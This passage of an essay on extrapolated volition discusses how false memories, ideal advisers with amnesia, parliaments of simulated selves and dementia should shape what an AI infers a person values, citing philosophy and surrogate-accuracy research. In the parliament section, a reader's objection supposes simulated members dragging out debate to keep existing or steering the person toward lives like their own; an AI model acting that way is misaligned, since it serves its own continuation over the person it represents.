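People who noticed the swap chose their original face again 82.5% of the time, nearly as often as after an ordinary trial. This hints that correction may preserve the original preference. But these people may have noticed the swap because they already felt strongly about the face, so their consistency may not have come from learning the truth.

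False memories of whole events are a harder test. Elizabeth Loftus and other psychologists have induced people to falsely remember getting sick after eating a particular food. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) summarises this research and reports that the false memory can make people less willing to eat that food. This resembles Fred's case because a dislike left by an event that never happened affects what someone does.

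Memories of this kind respond fairly well to correction. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) studied 52 people whose median age was 23, according to Inverse. Their parents supplied plausible childhood events that had never happened, such as getting lost. Over three interviews, some participants heard only that the events came from their parents. Others were also pressed hard to remember, with methods including guided imagery and praise for every detail they produced. By the end, 27% of the first group and 56% of the second had a false memory.

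The interviewer then explained that memories sometimes come from photographs or family stories, and that people partly reconstruct the past when they remember it. The rates fell to 15% and 23%. Memories of real events were less affected. A year later, after a full explanation of the study, only 5% still had a false memory.

Belief faded more slowly. Greene and colleagues report that just after the interviewer's explanation, about 60% of the participants under heavy pressure still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, about a quarter of all participants still accepted or remembered it. One possible reason is that some of the events did happen and the parents had forgotten them. Any correction an AI offers could be wrong in the same way. If the AI tells Fred that Steve never took the canoe, Steve may in fact have taken it.

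Greene and colleagues tested an ordinary debriefing on 123 people after an experiment designed to make them remember getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. They describe the debriefing as successful. But an event people no longer believe happened can still feel like a memory. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012), Clark, Nash and colleagues showed people doctored videos of themselves performing actions they had never performed. After the researchers admitted the videos were fake, belief in the actions fell, but something like a memory of them remained. Similarly, the psychologist Jean Piaget could still picture his nanny fighting off a kidnapper long after he learned that she had made the story up.

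If a preference depends on the belief rather than on the leftover image, someone who learns that the bad egg salad never existed should go back to eating egg salad. Greene and colleagues cite evidence that belief does drive behaviour. But people who read that arson caused a fire may go on believing it after a correction. Nash, Wheeler and Hope (2015), in *On the persuadability of memory*, note that a warning usually protects memories and attitudes better if it comes before the misleading message than after it. Claparède's patient avoided his hand without any belief about it that a correction could have changed. The most direct test would be to plant a food memory, correct it and then serve the food, but studies of reversal have concentrated on what people remember and believe.

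### Three rules for a leftover preference

The dynamic could keep preferences like these, drop those whose causes were false, or keep only those that survive vivid exposure to the facts.

The argument for keeping a preference is that it belongs to the person as they are now. Most people have forgotten where most of their tastes came from, and they would have few left if each needed a remembered reason. The choice-blindness experiments strengthen this argument by suggesting that there may be no true preference for the dynamic to restore. People whose preferences looked stable accepted the face they had not chosen and defended it, which Johansson and colleagues see as a difficulty for the whole idea of a true underlying preference.

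But keeping everything conflicts with Yudkowsky's starting example. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, and he avoids Steve because he thinks Steve stole his canoe. A dynamic that corrects his belief about the diamond should correct his belief about the canoe too. Keeping such a preference also rewards anyone who planted the memory behind it, whether a rival, a careless therapist or an AI system. The rule of keeping everything is most plausible for feelings that no longer depend on any belief, such as a mild liking for one face over another.

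Dropping a preference caused by a false memory would remove the incentive to tamper with memories. This also works well when there is good evidence of what the person wanted before. In the face experiments, the experimenter saw which photograph each person pointed to, so the dynamic could go back to that choice.

In ordinary life, however, it is hard to limit this rule. Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, argue that useful mental habits produce many false memories. People who had spent a short time in an office later remembered typical office items that had not been there. People who studied lists of related words recalled words that were not on the lists as often as words from the middle of the lists. If memory constantly fills gaps in this way, a great many preferences probably depend partly on some false detail, and a strict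 rule would discard them all.

A person can also come to hold a preference for reasons unrelated to its origin. A woman might give up eggs at eight because of a false memory of being sick. By forty, she might keep hens, like them and find the idea of eating eggs unpleasant for reasons unrelated to illness. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which Fred's hope of becoming a being who hates nobody is tied to a myth. The dynamic predicts that the hope will grow even after he stops believing the myth, and counts it in his favour. A rule based only on origins might discard the wish that stops Fred from killing Steve.

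Some causes of feelings are neither true nor false. The sad films in the amnesia experiment contained no claims about the patients' lives, so there was nothing to correct, but the sadness was still no reason for the patients to think anything had gone wrong for them. Even when a cause was false, the feeling remains a fact about the person. Fred could be miserable sharing a boat with Steve for a season whether or not the canoe story is true, and the dynamic has to count that misery even if it ignores the dislike that causes it.

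Brandt's test keeps only desires that survive exposure to the facts. It avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on where a desire came from. As Murphy (1999) quotes him, Brandt is looking for desires that "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth". The woman with the hens passes because the truth about her childhood does not affect her present reasons. Someone who avoids egg salad only because of the false memory would probably fail and start eating it again. Murphy points out that Brandt requires exposure only to established facts, whereas Sidgwick and Railton require full information. That makes the test easier for an AI to carry out, but if the only evidence about the canoe has burned, there may be no established fact to show Fred.

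The test relies on the truth to remove desires that do not deserve to stay, but sometimes the truth does not remove them. A person who knows that a memory is false may still have the image and perhaps some of the feeling. The more thoroughly someone has tampered with Fred, the more likely his dislike is to survive learning the truth, so the desires produced by the most successful manipulation could end up passing the test.

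Vivid repetition is also an odd way to do this, because it helps create false memories. Oeberst and colleagues used guided imagery to make people remember things that had not happened. If the AI has its facts wrong, showing Fred vivid scenes of an honest Steve could create a new false memory instead of removing an old one. Vividness can mislead even when every fact is correct. A patient who watches enough close-up film of an operation may stop wanting it, although they still need it and have learned nothing new about its risks.

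Loeb (1995) objects more generally to full-information theories. He thinks people find them attractive because they seem to fit two powerful intuitions. Roughly, what is good for someone should be able to move them, and they are in the best position to judge it when they know the facts. Loeb argues that no single theory can satisfy both intuitions, and that philosophers should give these theories up. Leftover feelings show how motivation and knowledge can separate, since Fred may know everything about the canoe and still be moved by a dislike that nothing he knows supports. Another critic, Rosati (1995), describes in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* the common thought that people could evaluate their options well if they had enough information all at once. If Fred had all the information and still recoiled from Steve, that would be a reason to doubt this thought.

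### Choosing a fishing partner

To compare the three rules, suppose Steve's skill is worth 6 points to Fred, and Fred's dislike of him counts for 10 points against. Left to himself, Fred chooses another partner. He would choose Steve if the dislike fell below 6 points.

| What happened | Keep the preference | Drop it if its cause was false | Brandt's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve stole the canoe, and Fred has forgotten | Avoid Steve | Avoid Steve | Depends on the whole story |
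| Steve did not steal it, but Fred remembers that he did | Avoid Steve | Fish with Steve | Fish with Steve if the dislike falls below 6 |
| Steve did not steal it, and Fred has forgotten the false memory too | Avoid Steve | Fish with Steve | Probably avoid Steve |

When the theft was real, the first two rules give the same answer, because the dislike has a true cause. Brandt's test may still give a different one, because more information can change even a preference with a true cause. If Fred relived the whole night, he might learn that Steve took the canoe to reach a drowning child. His dislike could then drop to 3, and he would be happy to fish with Steve.

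If Fred falsely remembers a theft, his choice after the memory is corrected depends on how much of his dislike of Steve rests on that belief. Suppose 7 of the 10 points do, and the other 3 come from a habit of recoiling when he sees Steve. The correction removes the 7, and Fred chooses Steve with some reluctance. If the proportions are reversed, the correction removes only 3 points, and he still chooses someone else. The experiments on false memories do not measure these proportions, even for simple food preferences such as a dislike of egg salad.

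The last row is the most awkward case. Fred once believed the story but has since forgotten it, so telling him that Steve did not steal his canoe corrects no belief. If his dislike has lasted this long without a reason, it may well survive the exposure in Brandt's test too. Forgetting the false memory therefore makes the dislike it caused harder to remove. Brandt's test could still succeed if repeated exposure to Steve's good qualities wore the dislike down, but that would be closer to persuading Fred to like Steve than to correcting a mistake.

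Yudkowsky's definition suggests also asking Fred, once he knows the facts, whether he wants his remaining dislike to count. If Fred hopes to hate nobody, he would probably disown a grudge over a theft that never happened. The dynamic could then infer that he wants to fish with Steve, perhaps after some time to get used to him. One of Johansson's students might not mind and keep the face they have grown to like, and letting them do so seems harmless.

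This extra step works only if nobody has tampered with the wish that Fred uses to judge his dislike. Suppose the rival also gave Fred false memories of his father holding grudges and of the whole village admiring his father for it. When Fred learns the truth about the canoe, he still dislikes Steve and is proud of it. To discount that pride, the dynamic would have to extrapolate from Fred as he was before he met the rival, or also correct his memories of his father, which might not remove the pride.

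## An ideal adviser who lives many lives with amnesia between them

Forgetting can also be a deliberate step in working out what is good for someone. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers an ideal adviser who lives many possible lives and loses the memory of each before starting the next. He thinks this is the most plausible way for an adviser to learn everything a full-information theory requires, but that it still fails, which is one of his reasons for calling such theories "unworkable".

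### Why the adviser has to forget

Some mistakes about one's own good can be corrected with a fact alone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. An adviser who knows that the marriage would fail can warn her. But people usually find out whether they love the taste of pineapple, another of Sobel's examples, by eating some.

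Sobel's case for amnesia, as crazy88 summarises it, rests on two claims. Nobody can evaluate certain lives without experiencing them, so the adviser has to live them. Living one life can also leave a person unable to experience another without bias, so the adviser has to forget each life before living the next.

Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates the second claim with an adviser who remembers his earlier lives. If every life includes 1963, the assassination of John F. Kennedy will shock him only the first time. In later lives he will not react to the news as the person living that life would have. Removing his memories of earlier lives restores the shock.

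Sobel's first claim requires only that people must experience some lives to judge them, and the lives people agonise over are good candidates. Other lives can be judged without experiencing them. For example, people can know that a year of reading would be better than a year of being beaten without living through the beatings.

### Fred as a monk and as a shipowner

Fred is now twenty, and he can either enter a monastery or join his uncle's shipping company. He has no firm views about God or money. The amnesia model would settle the matter like this:

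1. The adviser starts as a copy of Fred at twenty, with a far better memory and no tendency to make mistakes in reasoning.
2. He enters the monastery and forgets that he is an adviser. For fifty years he owns nothing and gets up at three to pray, and he gradually comes to feel the presence of God in the silence. He dies content.
3. He forgets the monastery and is twenty again.
4. He joins the company and eventually runs it. He marries, raises children, enjoys beating his competitors, and thinks that monks are hiding from life. He dies content this time too.
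5. He recovers both sets of memories at once and says which life he would want the actual Fred to want.

Campbell compares the process to dreaming. The adviser takes each life for reality while it lasts. On waking he remembers it vividly and can tell it apart from his waking experience.

The third step is difficult because habits and feelings can outlast the memory of what caused them. Claparède's amnesic patient forgot that he had pricked her with a pin but still avoided his hand. If the adviser loses only his episodic memories of the monastery, he may arrive at the shipping company with a dislike of noise and a habit of waking at three that he can't explain, and these would bias his second life. To prevent this, the procedure has to remove habits and feelings as well, which means putting the adviser back exactly as he was at twenty. In the formula V = E(S, K, M), both lives then begin from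 the same S.

### When the memories return

Resetting the adviser's memory keeps his life in the monastery from affecting his life as a shipowner, but he still remembers both together in the fifth step. Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it, because the adviser now sees it from a different evaluative perspective. The monk felt God's presence in the silence, but an adviser who also remembers fifty years in shipping may see only a cold man kneeling in the dark. The shipowner's triumphs may also look childish beside the monk's memories. The adviser could therefore recall every detail of both lives and still not appreciate either as the man living it did.

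Facts learned in one life also change how the adviser sees the other. Campbell imagines an adviser comparing a life in which a woman never learns of her husband's affair with one in which she finds out. Having lived both, the adviser knows that the first is deluded. Likewise, the shipowner might read in a newspaper that the abbot had been stealing from the monastery for years, while the monk trusted the abbot to the end. The adviser can no longer recall that trust without knowing it was misplaced. This may improve his advice, since Fred probably does not want to be deceived. But his judgment of the monk's life then depends on which other lives he happens to have lived.

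The order of recall could matter as well. Campbell points out that an ice cream may get a lower rating straight after Mint Chocolate Chip than after Lima Bean Delight. Similarly, the shipping years might seem thrilling or vulgar to an adviser who has just remembered the monastery. With two lives, one could try both orders and see whether the advice changes, but ten lives have 3,628,800 possible orders. Recovering everything at the same instant avoids choosing an order of recall, but the adviser still has to think about one thing before another.

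Ordinary memory would add its own distortions, such as giving too much weight to the worst moments and the end. Campbell therefore stipulates that the adviser can recall how each moment felt at the time, even if the person reassessed it later. He also asks an easier question than Sobel does, because his adviser only rates how satisfying each life was from the inside and does not say which one to want. Campbell allows that someone's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, a life that most people's advisers would hopefully not want for them.

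His adviser can revisit lives as often as she likes and compares them in pairs. A life gets two points for a win and one for a tie. Suppose she cannot tell whether X or Y is more satisfying, or whether Y or Z is, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X then scores 3, Y 2 and Z 1, so she gets a ranking even though two of the comparisons were ties. This is a sensible way to rank experiences on a single scale. Fred's adviser must also decide how much satisfaction should count against devotion or achievement, and the monk and the shipowner would disagree about that.

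Sobel also thinks the process might drive the adviser insane. We could require a sane adviser, but crazy88 points out that anyone similar enough to Fred to set the standard for his good might go mad, which would leave nobody to give advice. A reader of the post complains that this treats the adviser too much like a human being. We can imagine an adviser with a sturdier mind, but he may also be less like Fred.

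### Whether Fred should listen

Even if the adviser stays sane and remembers both lives accurately, Fred may have no reason to do what the adviser recommends. Rosati argues that a person might not recognise the judgements of their fully informed self as authoritative. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Likewise, if a person hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order chocolate pie gives her no reason to order it. The objection draws on one of the intuitions Loeb describes, that what is good for someone should be able to motivate them.

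Amnesia followed by total recall makes the adviser very different from Fred. Fred has twenty years of memories, which would be a sixth of what the adviser remembers after two more lives of fifty years each, and about 0.4% after a hundred such lives. It is hard to see why the attachments Fred formed in those twenty years would still guide someone who remembers dozens of other families, although shares of memory do not measure identity.

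Rosati also doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, unlike choosing an ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged. As Norlin puts her argument, an adviser able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so "chameleon-like" that he had no personality of his own with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks she shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. Norlin adds that whether real people would care what their advisers wanted is an empirical question.

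In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel makes the related point that the limitations full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. The monk's vow means what it does to him partly because he is giving up his only chance of a family. An adviser who also remembers having the shipowner's wife and children has not made that sacrifice.

There are two ways to narrow the gap. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motivations. If Fred already hopes to become more devout, the monk's opinion should carry some weight with him. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" works similarly, but it helps less if Fred hopes to become neither more nor less devout.

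The other way is to require less than complete information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory based on everything a person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also drops the requirement of complete information, and defends preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. Fred could spend a month in the monastery and a summer working for his uncle, and talk to old men who had chosen each life. He would keep all his memories and remain recognisably Fred, but he would miss anything about either life that takes decades to discover.

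### A parliament of Freds

crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the LessWrong post together, adapt a parliamentary model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They suggest simulating several versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote and make trades. In Fred's case, one member would be the monk and another the shipowner. Each remembers only his own life, so nobody has to forget anything or suddenly recall a second lifetime.

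The parliament also answers Sobel's "too many voices" objection. Fred's values change as he gets older, so an informed Fred at thirty and an informed Fred at sixty may give conflicting advice, and picking one seems arbitrary. In a parliament they can both vote. This is useful for lost memories in general, because a Fred extrapolated from before a loss can vote alongside one extrapolated from after it. The designers would not have to choose a single starting state, but they would have to decide how many seats each one gets.

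But no member has lived all the lives, as the authors admit. The monk has never run a company, and the shipowner has never spent a winter in silence. Trading helps them only a little. If the shipowner accepted a month's retreat every year in return for keeping the company, the trade would show how much each member wants what he is asking for, but not how much he would want it if he knew the other's life.

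The result also depends on how seats are divided among the simulated lives. If seven in ten simulated Freds join the company because their uncle makes it easy, and seats are proportional to numbers, the shipowners win by seven votes to three. This margin mostly reflects how tempting the offer was when Fred was twenty. The authors mention a worse possibility, in which most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane and a random selection produces a "vote by the mad".

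One reader of the post also asked why voting should settle comparisons of well-being within one person when people do not accept it as a final way of comparing the well-being of different people. Another pointed out that the members might not serve the actual Fred. They might drag out the debate to go on existing, push him towards whichever life would make him most like themselves, or decide that he isn't really them and just make his life as amusing as possible.

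The parliament's proponents reply that it only has to estimate what a person values, and that they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. This is reasonable when members from very different lives agree. If the monks and the shipowners all tell Fred to make peace with his sister, he should probably do it. But if he asks whether to become a monk, he may learn little more than that each member liked his own life.

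### Parallel copies

A commenter named Shmi would replace the amnesia with clones who live their lives at the same time. This prevents one life from influencing another, for instance through physical changes. The clones should have the same experiences as someone perfectly reset between lives, because each starts as the same twenty-year-old and knows nothing about the others.

Someone still has to compare the lives afterwards. If one clone receives all the memories, the difficulties of the fifth step return. If the clones stay separate, they are in the same position as the members of the parliament.

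Shmi recognises that the final comparison is still a problem and suggests fixing the criteria in advance. The actual Fred might assign weights to a long life, happiness, having children and influence on the world. The procedure scores every simulated life, and Fred picks one he finds acceptable from, say, the top ten. This gives the result more authority for Fred, since the standards are his own. But the monk's life will score badly on children however rewarding it turns out to be, and the point of living the lives was to find out what Fred's criteria had missed. Another reader objected that someone with such a well-defined way of scoring lives would not need the rest of the procedure. The reader also thought an adviser should sometimes use standards the actual person would reject, as when a drug has convinced someone that drinking bleach is a great idea.

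### A model that does not need to forget

A longer comment on the post denies that the adviser needs amnesia. Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote it, because the commenter calls an imagined version of himself "heroin!addict!Eliezer" and another reader mentions "Eliezer's reinterpretation" of the adviser idea.

The comment proposes that the AI construct a consistent set of preferences from its model of how Fred makes decisions. Yudkowsky calls this a construed volition. The AI then applies these preferences to an abstract model of the lives Fred could lead. It can consider the monastery and the shipping company together without living through either, so no memories have to be erased between lives or returned all at once at the end.

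Yudkowsky uses the same idea against Sobel's fear that an adviser who remembers far better lives would think Fred better off dead. Suppose the best life the adviser remembers is worth 100, Fred's is worth 40 and death is worth 0, so Fred's life is worth living. People tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so if the adviser treats Fred's life as a loss of 60 from what he is used to, he may score it at −120 and prefer death. Yudkowsky would have the AI convert such relative judgements into judgements of outcomes before comparing anything, which brings Fred's life back to 40. Another reader thought the adviser would obviously recommend raising Fred to the adviser's own level.

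Yudkowsky also questions whether a person's judgement of a life after living it is the right one. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it an excellent idea, and he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. He would rather have the AI work out how he would judge his possible future experiences by his present values, including experiences of satisfying desires he does not yet have. This is a strong reply to Sobel, because living a life can corrupt a person's judgement as well as inform it. The monk might be content because he has gained insight, or because fifty years of routine have made him content with anything.

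A model can also replace some kinds of experience. An AI that understands Fred's sense of taste could predict that he will love pineapple before he tries it. It might predict just as confidently that he would be happy as either a monk or a shipowner, but that wouldn't settle which he should become. If the main reason to choose the monastery is what prayer feels like after thirty years, a model without that feeling would be missing the main reason to choose it.

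Yudkowsky wants the model to be abstract because a full simulation of the monk might be a conscious person, whom the AI would have created only to decide whether Fred should become him. The parliament and the clones carry the same risk. Yudkowsky does not know how to build a volition that cares about conscious experiences without having any, and compares this to working out "how to accurately model things getting wet without modeling any water". He also concedes that his proposal only moves Sobel's problem of one life colouring another into the construction of the volition, where somebody still has to solve it.

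### Where deliberate forgetting helps

Amnesia is most useful when the adviser can give an answer before the memories come back. He could rate each day as he lives it, and the AI could store the ratings, much as the researchers in Toronto stored their patients' minute-by-minute reports of pain. He would then not have to recall two lifetimes at once. If the monk's days averaged 7 out of 10 and the shipowner's averaged 6, Fred would learn something about how the two lives feel.

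Fred would not learn whether a 7 from the monk means the same as a 7 from the shipowner, or how much the ratings should matter to him. For that he needs somebody who understands both lives, and the amnesia is meant to prevent anyone from understanding both while living either one. An adviser who wakes up with the monk's values will probably send Fred to the monastery, and one with the shipowner's values will probably send him to his uncle. Designers who build forgetting into an extrapolation also have to specify the adviser's state of mind when he compares the lives.

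## A patient with dementia and the records that speak for her

Unlike the imaginary adviser who lives several lives and gets all his memories back before giving advice, people with advanced dementia don't get theirs back, and somebody else often has to work out what they would want.

The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in a medical journal in 1991. She liked reading mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and she painted much the same picture day after day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when her mind was sound, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. He then imagined that she caught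 pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

### Earlier wishes and present contentment

Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good, such as close relationships and real achievements. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) traces his view to the ideas that nothing makes a person's life better in this deeper sense unless the person endorses its value, and that living by one's own convictions is good in itself. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin goes by the last one she had. On that view, years of dementia may be a bad end to her life, even if they feel pleasant.

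Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, thinks patients' interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities. Margo can still enjoy painting and can still suffer, so her enjoyment and suffering both count. Dignity and privacy matter to most people, but Dresser thinks it is nonsense to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. Franklin-Hall gives the example of Mr. Amato, who once thought privacy essential to living with dignity but now walks around his care home half-dressed and does not seem to mind. Dresser would see no harm to him if he can no longer grasp what privacy is for.

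Dresser also points out that people can misjudge what dementia will be like. Margo may have signed the document because she expected to be frightened and miserable. If so, she made the kind of mistake that extrapolated volition is supposed to correct, like Fred asking for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between these two. In a 1999 article she argues that patients can lose their view of life as a whole and still value particular things. To value something, they need only be able to say what is good about it and accept that they could be wrong. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this, and Jaworska would treat their present values like those of anyone else who has changed over the years. In later work she requires only that they care about something, meaning that they have a strong and lasting emotional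 attachment to it. Margo probably meets this lower standard if her pictures matter to her from one week to the next, but she may not if she simply likes the colours while she is painting.

Present wishes do not always favour treatment. Jaworska describes Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had found it unacceptable to withhold lifesaving measures for any reason. As Alzheimer's weakened his reasoning, most of his religious beliefs faded. Grieving for his wife, he now says he is ready to die, so he may no longer want the treatment his earlier wishes favoured.

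Franklin-Hall thinks Jaworska's threshold has strange results. In his example, Ms. Bell, at 85, happily gives away heirlooms she had always meant to keep in the family. She still cares about making her friends happy, so on Jaworska's account her old wish has no bearing on her interests. If by 88 she cares about nothing at all, her old wish counts again, although nothing about the heirlooms has changed.

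Franklin-Hall prefers to consider each former value separately. If a person can still understand why they once held a value and has dropped it anyway, they have changed their mind, and the old value no longer counts. If they have lost the ability to understand it, they never revised it, so it still counts, along with whatever they care about now. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who says that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". A scholar with dementia, for example, might lose all interest in his research and discover how much he enjoys his family's company. Franklin-Hall thinks it could be good for him both to have someone finish his projects and to have his family visit.

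Franklin-Hall argues against going only by a person's present reactions, using the example of Jay, a dying man who longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She leaves him a message forgiving him, but he feels so wretched when he hears it that it only annoys him. Most people would still think her forgiveness was good for Jay, because he was not fully himself in that moment. Franklin-Hall takes this to show that a person's authentic outlook matters more than their immediate response. The comparison with Margo is imperfect, because Jay would have welcomed the message on a better day, while Margo will never again think as she used to.

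When a patient's old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall asks what she would have wanted just before the illness if she could watch her present self with sympathy, knowing that she was about to become her. He does not claim that this settles end-of-life cases. But if the earlier Margo saw how happy she would be, she could no longer refuse the antibiotics out of fear of being miserable. She might still refuse them for another reason. This seems the most promising of the four views for extrapolation, because it corrects the error Dresser points out and keeps the rest of what Margo valued. Franklin-Hall concedes that it favours the earlier Margo, but replies that only the unimpaired woman can consider both points of view.

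Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes that she finds meaning and identity in the present moment rather than in past events. Franklin-Hall takes her concern seriously and says that a person can make it an enduring wish, too, that others treat her according to who she is at the time.

### Choosing a starting state

None of these writers discusses an extrapolation dynamic, but their views translate fairly easily into choices of S in the formula V = E(S, K, M).

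| View | Starting state | Margo's pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Margo before the illness | Withhold antibiotics |
| Dresser | Margo now | Treat |
| Jaworska | Margo now, until she can no longer value or care about anything | Treat, if she still can |
| Franklin-Hall | Her whole life, one value at a time | Depends on how the earlier Margo would react to her present self |

Jaworska's view requires choosing a date again once Margo stops caring about anything. The dynamic could go back to what she cared about when she signed the document, or to what she last cared about while she was ill. Franklin-Hall finds the first option more intuitive but thinks the second fits the logic of Jaworska's position better.

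Starting from Margo as she is now is difficult because extrapolation gives a person more knowledge and better reasoning, and with enough of both, she would no longer have dementia. She would be like someone with what Franklin-Hall calls "Hollywood amnesia", who remembers nothing from before an accident but is otherwise unimpaired. He thinks such a person's former values do not bear on her present interests, because she can learn what they were and judge them afresh. An extrapolated Margo might read her old document, agree with it, and refuse antibiotics for the actual Margo, who is enjoying her afternoon.

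The dynamic can therefore protect the present Margo only if it improves her very little. Jennifer Hawkins, whom Franklin-Hall also discusses, proposes such a limit. She imagines how a person would respond if they knew about the thing in question, without idealising them in any other way.

Giving both Margos all the facts might not make them agree. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers people whose preferences depend on the life they lead, such as a bachelor who wants to marry but would prefer to be single if he did. Information settles the matter if he wants marriage only on condition that he would still want it afterwards. But someone whose ideal is honesty can want to be honest in the future even if they have stopped caring about it by then. Bykvist sets aside conflicts between different times in one life, but his distinction helps with Margo. Her contentment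 cancels her refusal of treatment if she refused only on the assumption that she would hate having dementia, but not if she thought it wrong for her life to end that way.

The same choice arises for AI advisers that learn their users' values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks whether such an adviser should keep to the user's original values or adjust to their present ones as they change. He recommends that it reason with the user about whether they have changed their mind or only had a lapse. Margo would have needed to have that conversation before her illness advanced.

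### Yudkowsky on Alzheimer's disease

Yudkowsky mentions Alzheimer's when he explains why the first version of CEV should combine everyone's volitions instead of granting each person's wish separately. He thinks that extrapolating Alzheimer's patients on their own might show that they "lacked the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued". He groups them with infants and people with brain damage, and develops the argument mainly through infants. A six-month-old does not aim to become an adult. That aim comes from genes and parents, so an AI that followed only the infant's volition might produce a super-infant. Similarly, an AI that extrapolated Margo alone might give her mysteries and paint for ever, because she does not now aim to get her old self back.

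Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone else to grow into it. A six-year-old, for instance, would have to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding where to go from there. A child will normally reach that range in time, but Margo is moving away from it. To bring her back into the range, an AI would have to cure her and perhaps rebuild some of her memories from records.

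He does not insist on this. He allows that people in the distant future might prefer to let such minds go their own way, and he admits that "rescue" is the majority's word for it. He also favors starting with humanity's combined volition because it could later decide to give everyone their own wish. A system that began with individual wishes could not rewrite itself, so any mistake in its rules would be permanent.

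This is a good reason not to build an AI around Margo's isolated volition, but her doctors cannot cure her dementia and still have to decide whether to treat her pneumonia. Yudkowsky's advice for everyday life is closer to their situation. He says people helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. Margo would probably accept the antibiotics and be baffled if someone refused them in her name. He recognises exceptions, such as parents and children, and advanced dementia could be another.

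### How well relatives know her wishes

Anyone who sides with the earlier Margo still has to find out what she wanted. Dworkin imagined that she had signed a document, but most people never write one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, add that such documents often fail to cover the situation that arises. Doctors therefore ask surrogates, usually relatives, for a substituted judgement, meaning the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should choose it too. Dresser rejects the moral claim in cases like Margo's, while research on surrogates concerns the factual question.

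Incapacitated patients can't confirm whether a surrogate chose what they would have wanted, so researchers ask healthy or less ill people about hypothetical situations and have their surrogates guess the answers. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 of these studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* counts 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Over 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen, or who had already discussed treatment preferences with the patient, did not do significantly better.

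On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would be right about half the time, but even a high score can mean little when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study of hypothetical strokes, surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug and were right in 96% of 200 pairs. However, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.18.

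Surrogates do about as well when the imaginary patient has a cognitive impairment. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In a 1997 study it covers, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. This kind of conversation may therefore help more than the 2006 review suggests.

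Some surrogates may be judging what is best for the patient rather than predicting what the patient would choose. In a study of mainly white, educated American women, 78% gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A daughter who says Margo would want antibiotics may mean that Margo is happy and ought to have them.

### A model trained on Margo's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, a large survey would record people's characteristics, experiences and attitudes, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then predict what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 critique, describes the common objection that medical decisions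 should reflect a patient's own values rather than broad correlations with age, race or income. If a survey found that 70% of women like Margo would refuse antibiotics, her doctors could estimate how likely she would be to refuse, but they would not learn her reasons.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, the P4. Developers would take a large language model already trained on a huge body of general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on Margo's emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They could give a health questionnaire more influence than her shopping history by repeating it more often during training. The P4 would predict which treatments she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be.

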